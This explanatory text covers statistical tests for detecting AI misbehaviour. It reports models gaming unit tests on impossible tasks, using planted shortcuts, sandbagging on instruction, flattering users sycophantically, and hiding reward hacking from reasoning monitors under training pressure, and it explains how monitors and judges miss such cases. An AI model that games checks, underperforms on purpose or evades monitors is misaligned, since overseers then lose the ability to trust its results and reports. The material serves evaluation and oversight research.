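Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method both start by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With k tests and a 5% level, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, flagging each result until a p-value exceeds its cutoff. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the p-value in position i with 0.05 × i/k, finds the largest p-value that meets its cutoff, and flags that result and all those ranked before it. For independent tests,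 this keeps the average share of false flags among all flags at or below 5%.

The table applies both methods to invented results for one assistant on five topics.

| Topic | p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Law | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Politics | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Money | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| History | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

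Without a correction, the tester would flag four topics. Benjamini–Hochberg flags medicine, law and politics, and Holm flags only medicine and law. Holm suits a public accusation against a particular assistant, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for topics to examine further.

The correction for multiple comparisons must include every test the tester ran, even those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine older models on a test of 14,042 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, and after correcting for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

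Correcting for multiple tests also increases the amount of data needed. Dividing the 5% level equally among 50 topics gives a cutoff of 0.1% per topic, and detecting 82% agreement against 72% then takes about 293 independent exchanges on each topic instead of 113. If the sample size is fixed, the correction raises the smallest detectable difference instead. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, correcting for every pair of models raises that difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations with 100 observations.

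### When the result is not significant

Suppose an assistant agrees in 85 of 113 independent exchanges, or 75%. This is not significantly above a baseline of 72%, with a p-value of about 0.25. The 95% interval for the excess runs from about −6 to +11 points, so the result is consistent with both an honest assistant and the ten-point excess that the tester was looking for.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) reports a similar result. It compared two ways of storing an AI system's memory and found a difference of 0.009 in 172 cases, while the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 0.033. The paper describes this result as at least as consistent with an effect too small to detect as with no effect, and estimates that settling the question would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how changes in a prompt affect AI judges, likewise warns that a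 small estimate from a low-power test is not evidence of a small effect.

To claim that an assistant has little or no excess agreement, a tester must reverse the null hypothesis, assuming that the excess is at least ten points and checking whether the data rule this out. If the assistant is honest, about 102 independent exchanges give an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point excess at the 5% level. Ruling out a five-point excess takes about 459.

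The tester should choose that limit before seeing the data and report the interval whatever the result. With 15 agreements in 20 exchanges, for instance, the interval for the excess extends up to 19 points. The tester could report that the assistant probably doesn't agree with everyone, but not that it is honest.

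## Scores from graders that are too high or too low

When a grader replaces the user, the expected rate is the share of tasks that an honest attempt would pass. Testers have more control over this rate than over how often users are right, because they can rewrite a coding task so that honest work never passes.

### Tasks that honest work can't pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the unit tests in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems), to contradict the written task descriptions. In one version, they changed a single test to require a wrong answer, such as 5 where the description implies 4. In the other, they kept the original test alongside the wrong one, so the tests also contradict each other. The instructions told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop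 and explain if a test was wrong, so a model that follows them never passes.

Because the expected pass rate is zero, one pass is enough to reject the null hypothesis, and the observed pass rate is the rate of gaming. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong test. The table shows how the instructions affected pass rates on the software tasks with contradictory tests.

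| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict, with an option to stop and call for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | no figure | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | a much smaller drop |

On the contest problems with contradictory tests, changing only the wording of the instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, so these rates depend on the instructions as well as the model. Developers have since replaced all three models.

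An honest model's expected pass rate is slightly above zero, because some alterations don't create a real contradiction. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the alterations. For the software tasks, they ran the official solution and an empty one against the altered tests, and dropped every task where either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one wrong test and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They skipped this check for the contest problems because those came without official solutions. GPT-5's 2.9% pass rate on the contest problems is only three passes out of 103. If 1% of the problems were still solvable and GPT-5 solved them honestly, the chance of three or more passes would be about 8%. No plausible error rate could explain passes on 54% of 349 software tasks.

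It is less clear whether all these passes count as cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of them came from correcting a test that was wrong. Changing the test breaks an explicit instruction, but a user might well have wanted the correction.

A model that often games the tests on impossible tasks may still pass most ordinary tasks honestly. Suppose a model can honestly pass 80% of the tasks on a benchmark and games the tests on 54% of the rest. Its pass rate is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.54, or 91%, and about 12% of its passes are unearned. This assumes that models game the tests as often on hard tasks as on impossible ones. Zhong and colleagues found more gaming on altered tasks whose original versions were easy, so the real share of unearned passes could be lower.

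### Tests the model can't see

On ordinary tasks, a tester can hide some of the tests. A program that solves the problem should pass these too, but one fitted to the visible tests often won't.

Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, for 154 hard contest problems. They ran three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test, and people reviewed all 14.

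| What the reviewers found | Ordinary problems (145) | Problems with faulty or overly strict tests (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming of the tests | 2 | 5 |
| A shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 | 0 |
| An honest solution that was too slow or missed a case | 4 | 0 |

On the ordinary problems, failing a held-out test more often reflected an honest mistake than clear gaming. The held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's partial shortcuts, which passed every test because the tests covered too few kinds of input.

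Gabor and colleagues also gave the code to language models acting as judges. On the ordinary problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases. The researchers conclude that held-out tests added very little to the judges, though the tests are cheaper and could screen submissions first. The evidence is limited because there were only 12 true cases to find. People checked every submission that some method had flagged but only a sample of the others, so gaming that no method flagged could have gone unnoticed.

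### A paired test on visible and hidden results

Suppose each of 200 tasks has two equally large sets of tests, drawn at random from the same pool, and an agent can see and run only one set. The numbers are invented.

| Visible set | Held-out set | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 120 |
| Pass | Fail | 24 |
| Fail | Pass | 8 |
| Fail | Fail | 48 |

The agent passes 72% of the visible sets and 64% of the held-out sets. As in the reversal test with user opinions, only the 32 tasks where the agent passes one set and fails the other are informative. If seeing the tests made no difference, the agent would have a 0.35% chance of passing only the visible set on 24 or more of those tasks.

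But honest programmers also do better on tests they can see. They run the visible tests and fix the bugs they find, while bugs that only a held-out test would expose stay in the program. An honest agent will therefore pass only the visible tests on more tasks than it passes only the held-out tests, and with enough tasks this statistical test would flag it. A significant result shows only that the visible score overstates the agent's ability.

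To test for gaming, the tester needs to know how often honest solutions that pass the visible tests fail the held-out ones. In the invented data, 24 of the 144 solutions that passed the visible tests failed a held-out one, or 17%. The chance of 24 or more such failures is 0.9% if the rate for honest solutions is 10%, but about 21% if that rate is 14%. In the results of Gabor and colleagues, only 4 of about 262 apparently honest solutions to ordinary problems passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, or 1.5%. That figure is specific to their problems and tests, and honest programs could fail far more often on larger pieces of software or when the held-out tests are written separately to be more demanding. Held-out tests may also enforce a requirement that the task description never mentions.

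The number of held-out tests a program fails can help distinguish an honest solution from one that merely stores the expected answers to the visible tests. Every honest solution that Gabor and colleagues found in this group failed just one held-out test, whereas a program that stores answers should fail most of them.

### Games with planted shortcuts

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts, such as a file containing the answer, in 21 text games including Wordle and Sudoku. A program records each time an agent uses one, so no judge is needed. Twelve models played sets of three games, remembering earlier games within each set. On average, they used a shortcut at least once in 17.2% of sets, with rates from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They won 52.1% of the games in which they used no shortcuts.

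The win rate in games without shortcuts may be too high to use as the expected rate for honest play, because agents choose when to use a shortcut. In three of the games, Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty and found that most models used shortcuts more often as the game got harder. The games without shortcuts may therefore be the easier ones. In this invented example, a shortcut always wins the game.

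| Games | Honest win rate | Games with a shortcut | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 80% | 10% | 82% |
| Hard half | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| All | 55% | 30% | 73.5% |

The agent wins 62% of the games in which it uses no shortcut, because most of those games are easy. A tester who takes 62% as the expected rate finds an excess of 11 points, when the true excess is 18.5. The correct expected rate is 55%, which the tester would get by having the same agent play the same games with the shortcuts removed.

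The effect of difficulty is compatible with ImpossibleBench, where models gamed the easy tasks more. Honest work fails on every ImpossibleBench task, so the difficulty of the original task affects only how much of the software a model must understand before it can do anything, including game the tests. Roth and colleagues likewise found that models used a shortcut less often when it was harder to find. These results fit the idea that gaming becomes more common as honest success gets harder and less common as the shortcut gets harder.

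Games in the same run are also far from independent. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again. A tester should therefore treat the whole run as one group, just like exchanges in the same conversation. The recorded rate may be slightly too high, because opening the answer file counts as gaming even if the agent was only looking around.

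### Reading the passing runs

Most benchmarks have no planted shortcuts. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, instead had language models read the full records of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to measure, and they call the share of such passes the integrity gap. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the record contains evidence of how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. The remaining unearned passes include wrong or incomplete work that the grader accepted.

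The largest gaps were on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned passes | Integrity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 0 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 0 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 | 4% |

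Most of this would not be visible from pass counts. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed all 104 of their tasks, but the records of GPT-5.6 Sol contain 71 violations and those of GPT-5.1 Codex only two. An excess-success test would treat the two records identically and flag both as suspicious unless an honest attempt passes at least 97% of the tasks.

Most of the violations came from one weakness that let agents find the official solution in the software's stored history. The sharp fall in violations among the newest models is harder to explain, because Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to that history or to the internet. They decline to attribute the fall to better alignment.

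Part of the fall also comes from calculating the rates only over passed tasks. A model that stops gaming a task will often fail it, which removes the task from the calculation. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had 24 violations, or 67%, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1. The missing tasks therefore account for only about seven points of the fall.

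The verdicts depend on the judges. Two of the researchers separately labelled 39 runs and agreed in 34 of them on whether the pass was earned, although kappa was only 0.25. One of the two was consistently harsher. The model judges matched the people on all 31 runs where the two agreed on the full three-way label. This result is encouraging, but it is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11% and excludes the runs that people found hard to classify.

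Closing the shortcut and running the task again serves the same purpose as a neutral prompt. In one task, three models had each passed by downloading a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. Luo and colleagues cut off internet access and gave each model three new attempts. Only one of the nine attempts passed, and the judges considered it legitimate. One in nine is a direct but crude estimate of the expected pass rate for that task. The shortcut has to be fully closed. In another task, the researchers blocked one route to the hidden material, and an agent reached it by another.

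### How well judges detect gaming

The judges that did well on EvilGenie do worse on more complicated work. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models records of passes on impossible tasks, where every pass was a known case of cheating. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the cases on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on software tasks. They sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as a claim that the program had to stay compatible with older versions.

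*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of gaming and tested six inexpensive models as judges on six of those datasets. False alarm rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. Among the judges that completed every dataset, the four strongest were 11 to 16 points less accurate on the two datasets in which an agent uses tools over many steps, and caught 25 to 28 points fewer of the real cases. Those two datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause.

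Using a judge's error rates from simple tasks to correct its results on complex ones can produce a badly wrong estimate of gaming. Suppose a judge flags 12% of an agent's passes as gamed and has a false alarm rate of 2%. If it catches 88% of gamed passes, the correction for labelling errors gives (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.88 − 0.02), or about 12% of passes gamed. If it catches only half, the estimate rises to about 21%.

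### Scores below chance

Evaluators also worry about scores that are too low, because a model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this, a tester can reverse the excess-success test and look for too few successes.

Neuropsychologists have long used such a test on people who may be faking memory loss. In a typical symptom validity test, the patient sees a series of items and later picks each one from a pair. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. The chance of getting 15 or fewer out of 50 right by guessing is 0.3%, so a patient who scores that low probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

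Here the tester knows the expected rate exactly, because it depends on the number of options and not on anyone's ability. But Cacioli (2026) notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* that below-chance scores are rare even among people known to be faking, so clinicians combine several tests. The test is also weaker when there are more options. With two options, an honest guesser has a 3% chance of getting five answers wrong in a row. With ten options, an honest guesser is wrong 90% of the time, so it takes 29 wrong answers in a row for the probability to fall below 5%.

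Cacioli tried the method on three small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Cacioli instructed the models to underperform and answer like a much weaker model. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% chance rate, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama followed it, and its score in psychology fell from 58% to 42%, but it did so by answering E or F 58% of the time, wherever the right answer was. Qwen and Phi were able to avoid right answers, however. When Cacioli told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi scored 3.0%, so the two instructions evidently led to different behaviour.

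The questions always listed their options in the same order, so Llama might have favored E and F because of something about the options listed there. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotated the options on 2,000 questions. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after it. With rotated options, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Its honest score was 38%, so an instruction to do badly nearly doubled its accuracy on the questions with the answer at E.

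Cacioli had named one test in advance as decisive, but its result was ambiguous. He had predicted that Llama would keep the same letter on more than half of the questions after the rotation, and it did so on 37%. Llama's preference is clear in the totals but doesn't determine each answer.

These results also show how the below-chance test can mislead. About a tenth of the questions, or roughly 200, had their answer at A. A guesser would score 4.3% or less on that many questions well under 1% of the time, so a tester who used only those questions would wrongly conclude that Llama knew the answers and was avoiding them, when it was mostly just choosing other letters. Spreading the right answers evenly over the positions prevents this mistake, because a respondent who knows nothing will then score about 10% whichever letter it favours.

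Cacioli suggests looking at the spread of letters instead of the score. If pᵢ is the share of answers at position i, the normalised entropy for ten options is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀) / log 10

The entropy of a model's answer letters equals 1 when the model uses all the letters equally and 0 when it always gives the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it was underperforming. The check worked for one small model, and nobody knows how often other unusual instructions would produce the same drop in an honest model. It would miss a model that chose plausible wrong answers at varied positions.

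### Unlikely patterns of answers

Another method, taken from human testing, is to examine which questions a respondent gets right. Someone who fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an odd pattern of answers, even if their total score is normal. Examiners use such patterns to look for cheating and careless answering.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to language models. They first used the answers of up to 192 models to estimate how hard each question was. In their formula, the probability that a model with ability θ passes question j is

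Pⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

where bⱼ is the difficulty of the question and aⱼ describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Once the tester has estimated a model's ability, the formula gives the probability of its whole pattern of answers. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing an easy question and a 20% chance of passing a hard one. Passing only the easy one has a probability of 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. Passing only the hard one has a probability of 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. Both records have one pass out of two, but one is 76 times as likely as the other.

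A person-fit statistic summarises this over all the questions. It takes the logarithm of the probability of the observed pattern, subtracts the value expected for a model of that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A very negative result means an honest model of that ability would be unlikely to produce the pattern.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic on 196 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, where a refusal counts as a pass. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. These instructions concealed how readily the models would normally help with harmful requests, rather than what knowledge they had, and made their safety scores too high. In some runs the extra caution applied to every request, and in others it applied only to the kind of request the model handled worst or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The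 researchers set the cutoff so that the statistic would flag 10% of the unmodified models.

| When the model became more cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| On its weakest category only | 90% |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every request | 35% |

Person-fit largely misses a uniform change because a model that acts more cautious about everything looks like an honest model that is more cautious. The tester needs a standard from outside the data, as with a set of studies whose effects are all inflated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of the uniform changes by comparing each model with its own earlier results, and 94% to 97% of every kind of change by using both checks. However, two checks will raise more false alarms than one, and comparing a model with its past results is useless if it has behaved the same way in every test.

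Below-chance tests and person-fit statistics come from the study of people and rest on assumptions about how people fake. The logic of the below-chance test is sound for any respondent, but it only catches those who fake by avoiding right answers, and the one small model that followed the instruction to underperform did something else. Person-fit statistics worked better on models, but only for selective changes. A tester can't tell in advance which human test will work, so each one needs new trials on models, with honest models to measure false alarms and several ways of underperforming to measure detection. The trials so far all used models that followed a prompt. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for a model that underperforms for its own strategic reasons, but tries it only in simulations. A model that had learned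 to underperform during training might leave a different pattern from any of these.

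## Running the tests on live assistants

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI didn't stop the update before launch. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

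The A/B tests were badly suited to finding this problem because they used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal. A model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing would therefore do well on these tests.

OpenAI could have labelled the A/B conversations for agreement instead. Random assignment gives the two versions similar users and questions, so the old version's agreement rate is a baseline for the new one. Detecting a rise from 72% to 82% would take about 218 independent exchanges with each version, and detecting a rise from 72% to 74% would take about 6,100. A company with ChatGPT's traffic could collect either sample quickly.

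This comparison would show only that the update agreed with users more than its predecessor did, and the predecessor may itself have been sycophantic. The update might also agree more because it is more accurate, if the old model often contradicted users who were right. A reversal test would avoid both problems and would need no real users, but its prompts would have to resemble the conversations that went wrong, because an assistant that resists a false claim about geography can still encourage someone to quit their job in anger.

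OpenAI's account gives no agreement rates, so it is unclear whether a test would have detected a problem. A clear result might have changed the decision, though, because OpenAI chose to follow favourable measurements rather than a few testers' impressions. It has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let qualitative concerns block a launch.

### Grading conversations one at a time

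Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports figures on sycophancy in real conversations. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

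It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the sample, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Users pushed back in about 16% of conversations, which implies an overall rate slightly above 10%, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent with the reported 9%.

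This method grades the content of each conversation, while an agreement test compares a rate with a baseline. Grading can identify the conversations that went wrong and detect excessive praise that a count of agreements would miss. The tester also doesn't need to know how often users are right. But the classifier's own standard replaces the baseline, and the classifier's mistakes matter a lot when the rate is low. If it catches 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the true rate is about 5% overall and about 27% for conversations about relationships. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may share some of the leanings of the models it graded.

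An agreement test can also reveal a bias that is hard to see in any single conversation. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes agreed outright that a user's partner was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Any one of those verdicts might be correct. But if both partners in each dispute ask an assistant separately, and it sides with the user in 90% of these conversations, it must have sided with both partners in at least 80% of the disputes. In reality, the partner who asks may be right more often. A tester can allow for this by rewriting each dispute from the other partner's side and asking again.

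Anthropic used its findings to create training data for later models. It then gave those models the start of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The comparison may favour the newer model, since the conversations were selected because older models had failed in them. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

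### Checking the record repeatedly

A study like this gives a result for one period, but a monitor checks an assistant repeatedly, and each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. If a tester checks an assistant's growing record at five evenly spaced points, with a 5% cutoff each time, about 13% of honest assistants will fail at least once. With ten checks, about 17% will, and if the checks never end, every honest assistant will eventually fail.

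Sequential tests allow the tester to check after every exchange without this inflation. The simplest one multiplies likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each outcome is under two hypotheses. Suppose an honest assistant would agree 72% of the time and the tester wants to detect a rate of 82%. An agreement is 0.82/0.72, or 1.139, times as likely under the second rate. A disagreement is 0.18/0.28, or 0.643, times as likely. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

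log score = 0.130 × agreements − 0.442 × disagreements

The tester raises an alarm if the score ever reaches log(1/α), where α is the false alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is log(100), or 4.605. If the assistant never disagrees, the score reaches the threshold after 36 agreements. Each disagreement cancels about 3.4 agreements.

The method works because an honest assistant's multiplier averages exactly 1 (0.72 × 1.139 + 0.28 × 0.643). Statisticians call a non-negative quantity an e-value if its average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. If the bets are fair, a gambler who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $100 has at most a 1% chance of getting there, because otherwise the average outcome would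 exceed $1. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the tester checks the data.

The table shows how long the test takes on average, assuming independent exchanges.

| Actual agreement rate | Average exchanges before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 82% | 172 |
| 87% | 84 |
| 92% | 55 |
| 100% | 36 |

A test with a fixed sample needs 187 exchanges to detect an 82% agreement rate with 80% power at the same false alarm rate. The sequential test is a little faster on average, and if it runs long enough it will always detect that rate. It is slower against extreme sycophancy because it needs 36 straight agreements to flag an assistant, while a fixed test of 15 exchanges would flag 15 agreements out of 15. A tester who expects extreme cases can reduce the 36 to 19 by setting the target rate at 92% instead of 82%.

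Researchers already use such tests on other AI behaviour. *E-valuator* (2025) applies them to AI agents, using another program's scores for each step of an agent's work. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, the null hypothesis is that the agent is on course to succeed, and the test's score is again a likelihood ratio with an alarm threshold of 1/α. The ratio has to be estimated from past runs, so the guarantee depends on how well those runs represent new ones.

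### Detecting a change

The basic sequential test is slow to detect sycophancy in an assistant that starts out honest and becomes sycophantic later. After 1,000 honest exchanges, the log score will be around −30. If an update then raises the agreement rate to 82%, the score will take almost 1,300 more exchanges to reach the threshold.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

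new score = max(0, old score + 0.130) after an agreement

new score = max(0, old score − 0.442) after a disagreement

Even an honest assistant will eventually set off an alarm, so the tester controls the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. A threshold of log(10,000), or 9.21, keeps false alarms at least 10,000 exchanges apart on average. The test then detects a change to 82% within about 340 exchanges on average. A busy assistant may get through 10,000 exchanges in minutes. Raising the threshold to 20.7 keeps false alarms at least a billion exchanges apart on average, while the average detection delay rises only to about 770 exchanges.

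When the tester knows the date of an update, it is better to compare the two versions directly. Richter and colleagues send the same prompts to both and bet on the difference in their scores. For agreement, the tester could multiply the winnings by 1.4 whenever only the new version agrees with the user and by 0.6 whenever only the old version does. If the two versions agree equally often, these cases are equally likely and the bets are fair. After 20 cases where only the new version agrees and six where only the old one does, the winnings are 1.4²⁰ × 0.6⁶, or about 39, which is above the threshold of 20 for a 5% false alarm rate.

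Richter and colleagues use a neural network that learns to bet as the scores come in. They tested it on toxic language by removing the safety training from three small models. It detected almost 80% of the changes even in the altered versions of Llama 3 8B that differed least from the original, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. A tolerance setting shrinks the winnings slightly after each bet so that only changes above a chosen size trigger an alarm. An agreement monitor needs a similar setting because two versions of an assistant will rarely agree with users at exactly the same rate.

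### Users, topics and versions

Sycophancy that affects only a few users can be hard to see in an overall agreement rate. If an assistant always agrees with 1% of its users and is honest with everyone else, its agreement rate rises from 72% to 72.28%. A fixed-sample test would need about 159,000 exchanges to detect that increase. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, so sycophancy plausibly varies between users.

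If each of a million users is monitored separately with a 1% false alarm rate, honest behaviour could set off up to 10,000 alarms. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which concerns automated searches for failures in AI models, draws on e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that uses e-values. The tester ranks the K users from the highest e-value to the lowest, finds the largest k for which the user in position k has an e-value of at least K / (0.05 × k), and flags the top k. This keeps the average share of flags that are false at or below 5%, even if the users' records are not independent.

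If the method flags 1,000 of the million users, for example, each must have an e-value of at least 20,000. To reach that value, an assistant would have to agree with a user 77 times in a row instead of 36. Most people will never have that many suitable exchanges, so per-user monitoring can find only heavy users with an extreme problem. Grouping users by topic, language or use of the memory feature gives more data per group and still shows some of the differences between users.

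### Alarms caused by the questions

Sequential tests prevent the extra false alarms that come from repeated checking, but not those that come from a wrong baseline. If the honest agreement rate is really 75% instead of the assumed 72%, about 13% of honest assistants will eventually set off an alarm that was supposed to go off for 1% of them. If the rate is above about 77%, an honest assistant's log score rises on average, so it is certain to set off the alarm eventually.

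A change in what users ask could easily cause this. In the running example, an honest assistant agrees on all of the easy questions and 44% of the hard ones. If the share of easy questions rises from 50% to 60%, perhaps because a school term has started, its agreement rate rises from 72% to almost 78%.

The remedy is to use a separate expected rate for each type of question. An agreement on an easy question then adds nothing to the score. On a hard question, where the tester compares 44% with 64%, an agreement adds 0.375 and a disagreement subtracts 0.442. A change in the mix of easy and hard questions no longer matters, and detection takes about 115 exchanges in total instead of 172.

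Dependence between exchanges can also invalidate a sequential test's false alarm guarantee. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a test of this family to detect changes in the errors of forecasts of weather, electricity use, traffic and other data, with a promised false alarm rate of 5%. On artificial data that met its assumptions, the test raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On the real data, with no disturbance added, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, when the guarantee would have allowed about seven. CUSUM-type detectors also raised alarms in all 135. The real data may have contained genuine changes, but the complete system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data that contained none.

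Consecutive forecasts in this study overlapped heavily. Successive exchanges with one user are also related, so the warning applies to conversations too. Han and Qu recommend first running the monitor on clean data and counting the alarms. For an assistant, answers to neutral prompts can serve as clean data. Too many alarms on them would mean that the baseline is wrong or the exchanges are too dependent. Taking only one exchange from each user removes most of the dependence.

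### After an alarm

The worst damage in Han and Qu's experiments came from the system automatically adjusting its forecasting method after an alarm. During one disturbance in the weather data, this made the error about 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor. An automatic response to an agreement alarm, such as an instruction to challenge users more, could also make an honest assistant worse, and it would change the data that the monitor uses.

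*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends linking alarms to recalibration, audits and human review. A sensible first step would be to check whether the questions, the users or the labelling model changed around the time of the alarm. If not, the developer could run a reversal test on the topics that raised the alarm, because its 50% baseline doesn't depend on who is asking. People could then read a sample of the conversations. Restoring an earlier version of the assistant is reasonable if these checks confirm the problem, or sooner if the possible harm is serious.

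Human review raises a privacy problem, since the most revealing conversations are often the most personal. Anthropic therefore relied on automated graders, and people checked only a small number of conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. Those conversations may be unusual, so the graders may be more or less accurate on the rest.

A sequential test needs very little stored data. A program can label an exchange, update the log score, and then delete both the text and the label, keeping only one number per group. But if the score later triggers an alarm, nobody can check the labels behind it. Keeping a small random sample of conversations, with users' consent, would allow some checking.

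### Training against the statistic

Training an assistant to lower its measured excess agreement is risky, because pointless disagreement lowers the agreement rate just as well as honesty does. The table shows this for yes/no questions in the running example, where users are right 70% of the time.

| Assistant | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72% | 90% |
| Repeats the user's view in 36% of exchanges | 82% | 83% |
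| Does the same, but also contradicts users at random | 72% | 76% |

The third assistant reverses about 12% of the answers in which it would have agreed. Its agreement rate exactly matches an honest assistant's, so it passes the test, but it is the least accurate of the three. Testers therefore need to measure accuracy alongside agreement. They should also count how often the assistant contradicts users who are right.

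Training could also replace open agreement with omissions, which model labellers tend to miss. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect in a different setting. In a small training run, separate from Google's production models, training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking, or gaming the grader, became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the model's solutions associated with such gaming became 26% more common. The share of gamed solutions not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

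A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning gaming about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the mentions to stop. This shows that a measure can fall while behaviour stays the same or gets worse. But the evidence comes from one small run and concerns written reasoning, so it doesn't show that training against an agreement rate would have the same result.

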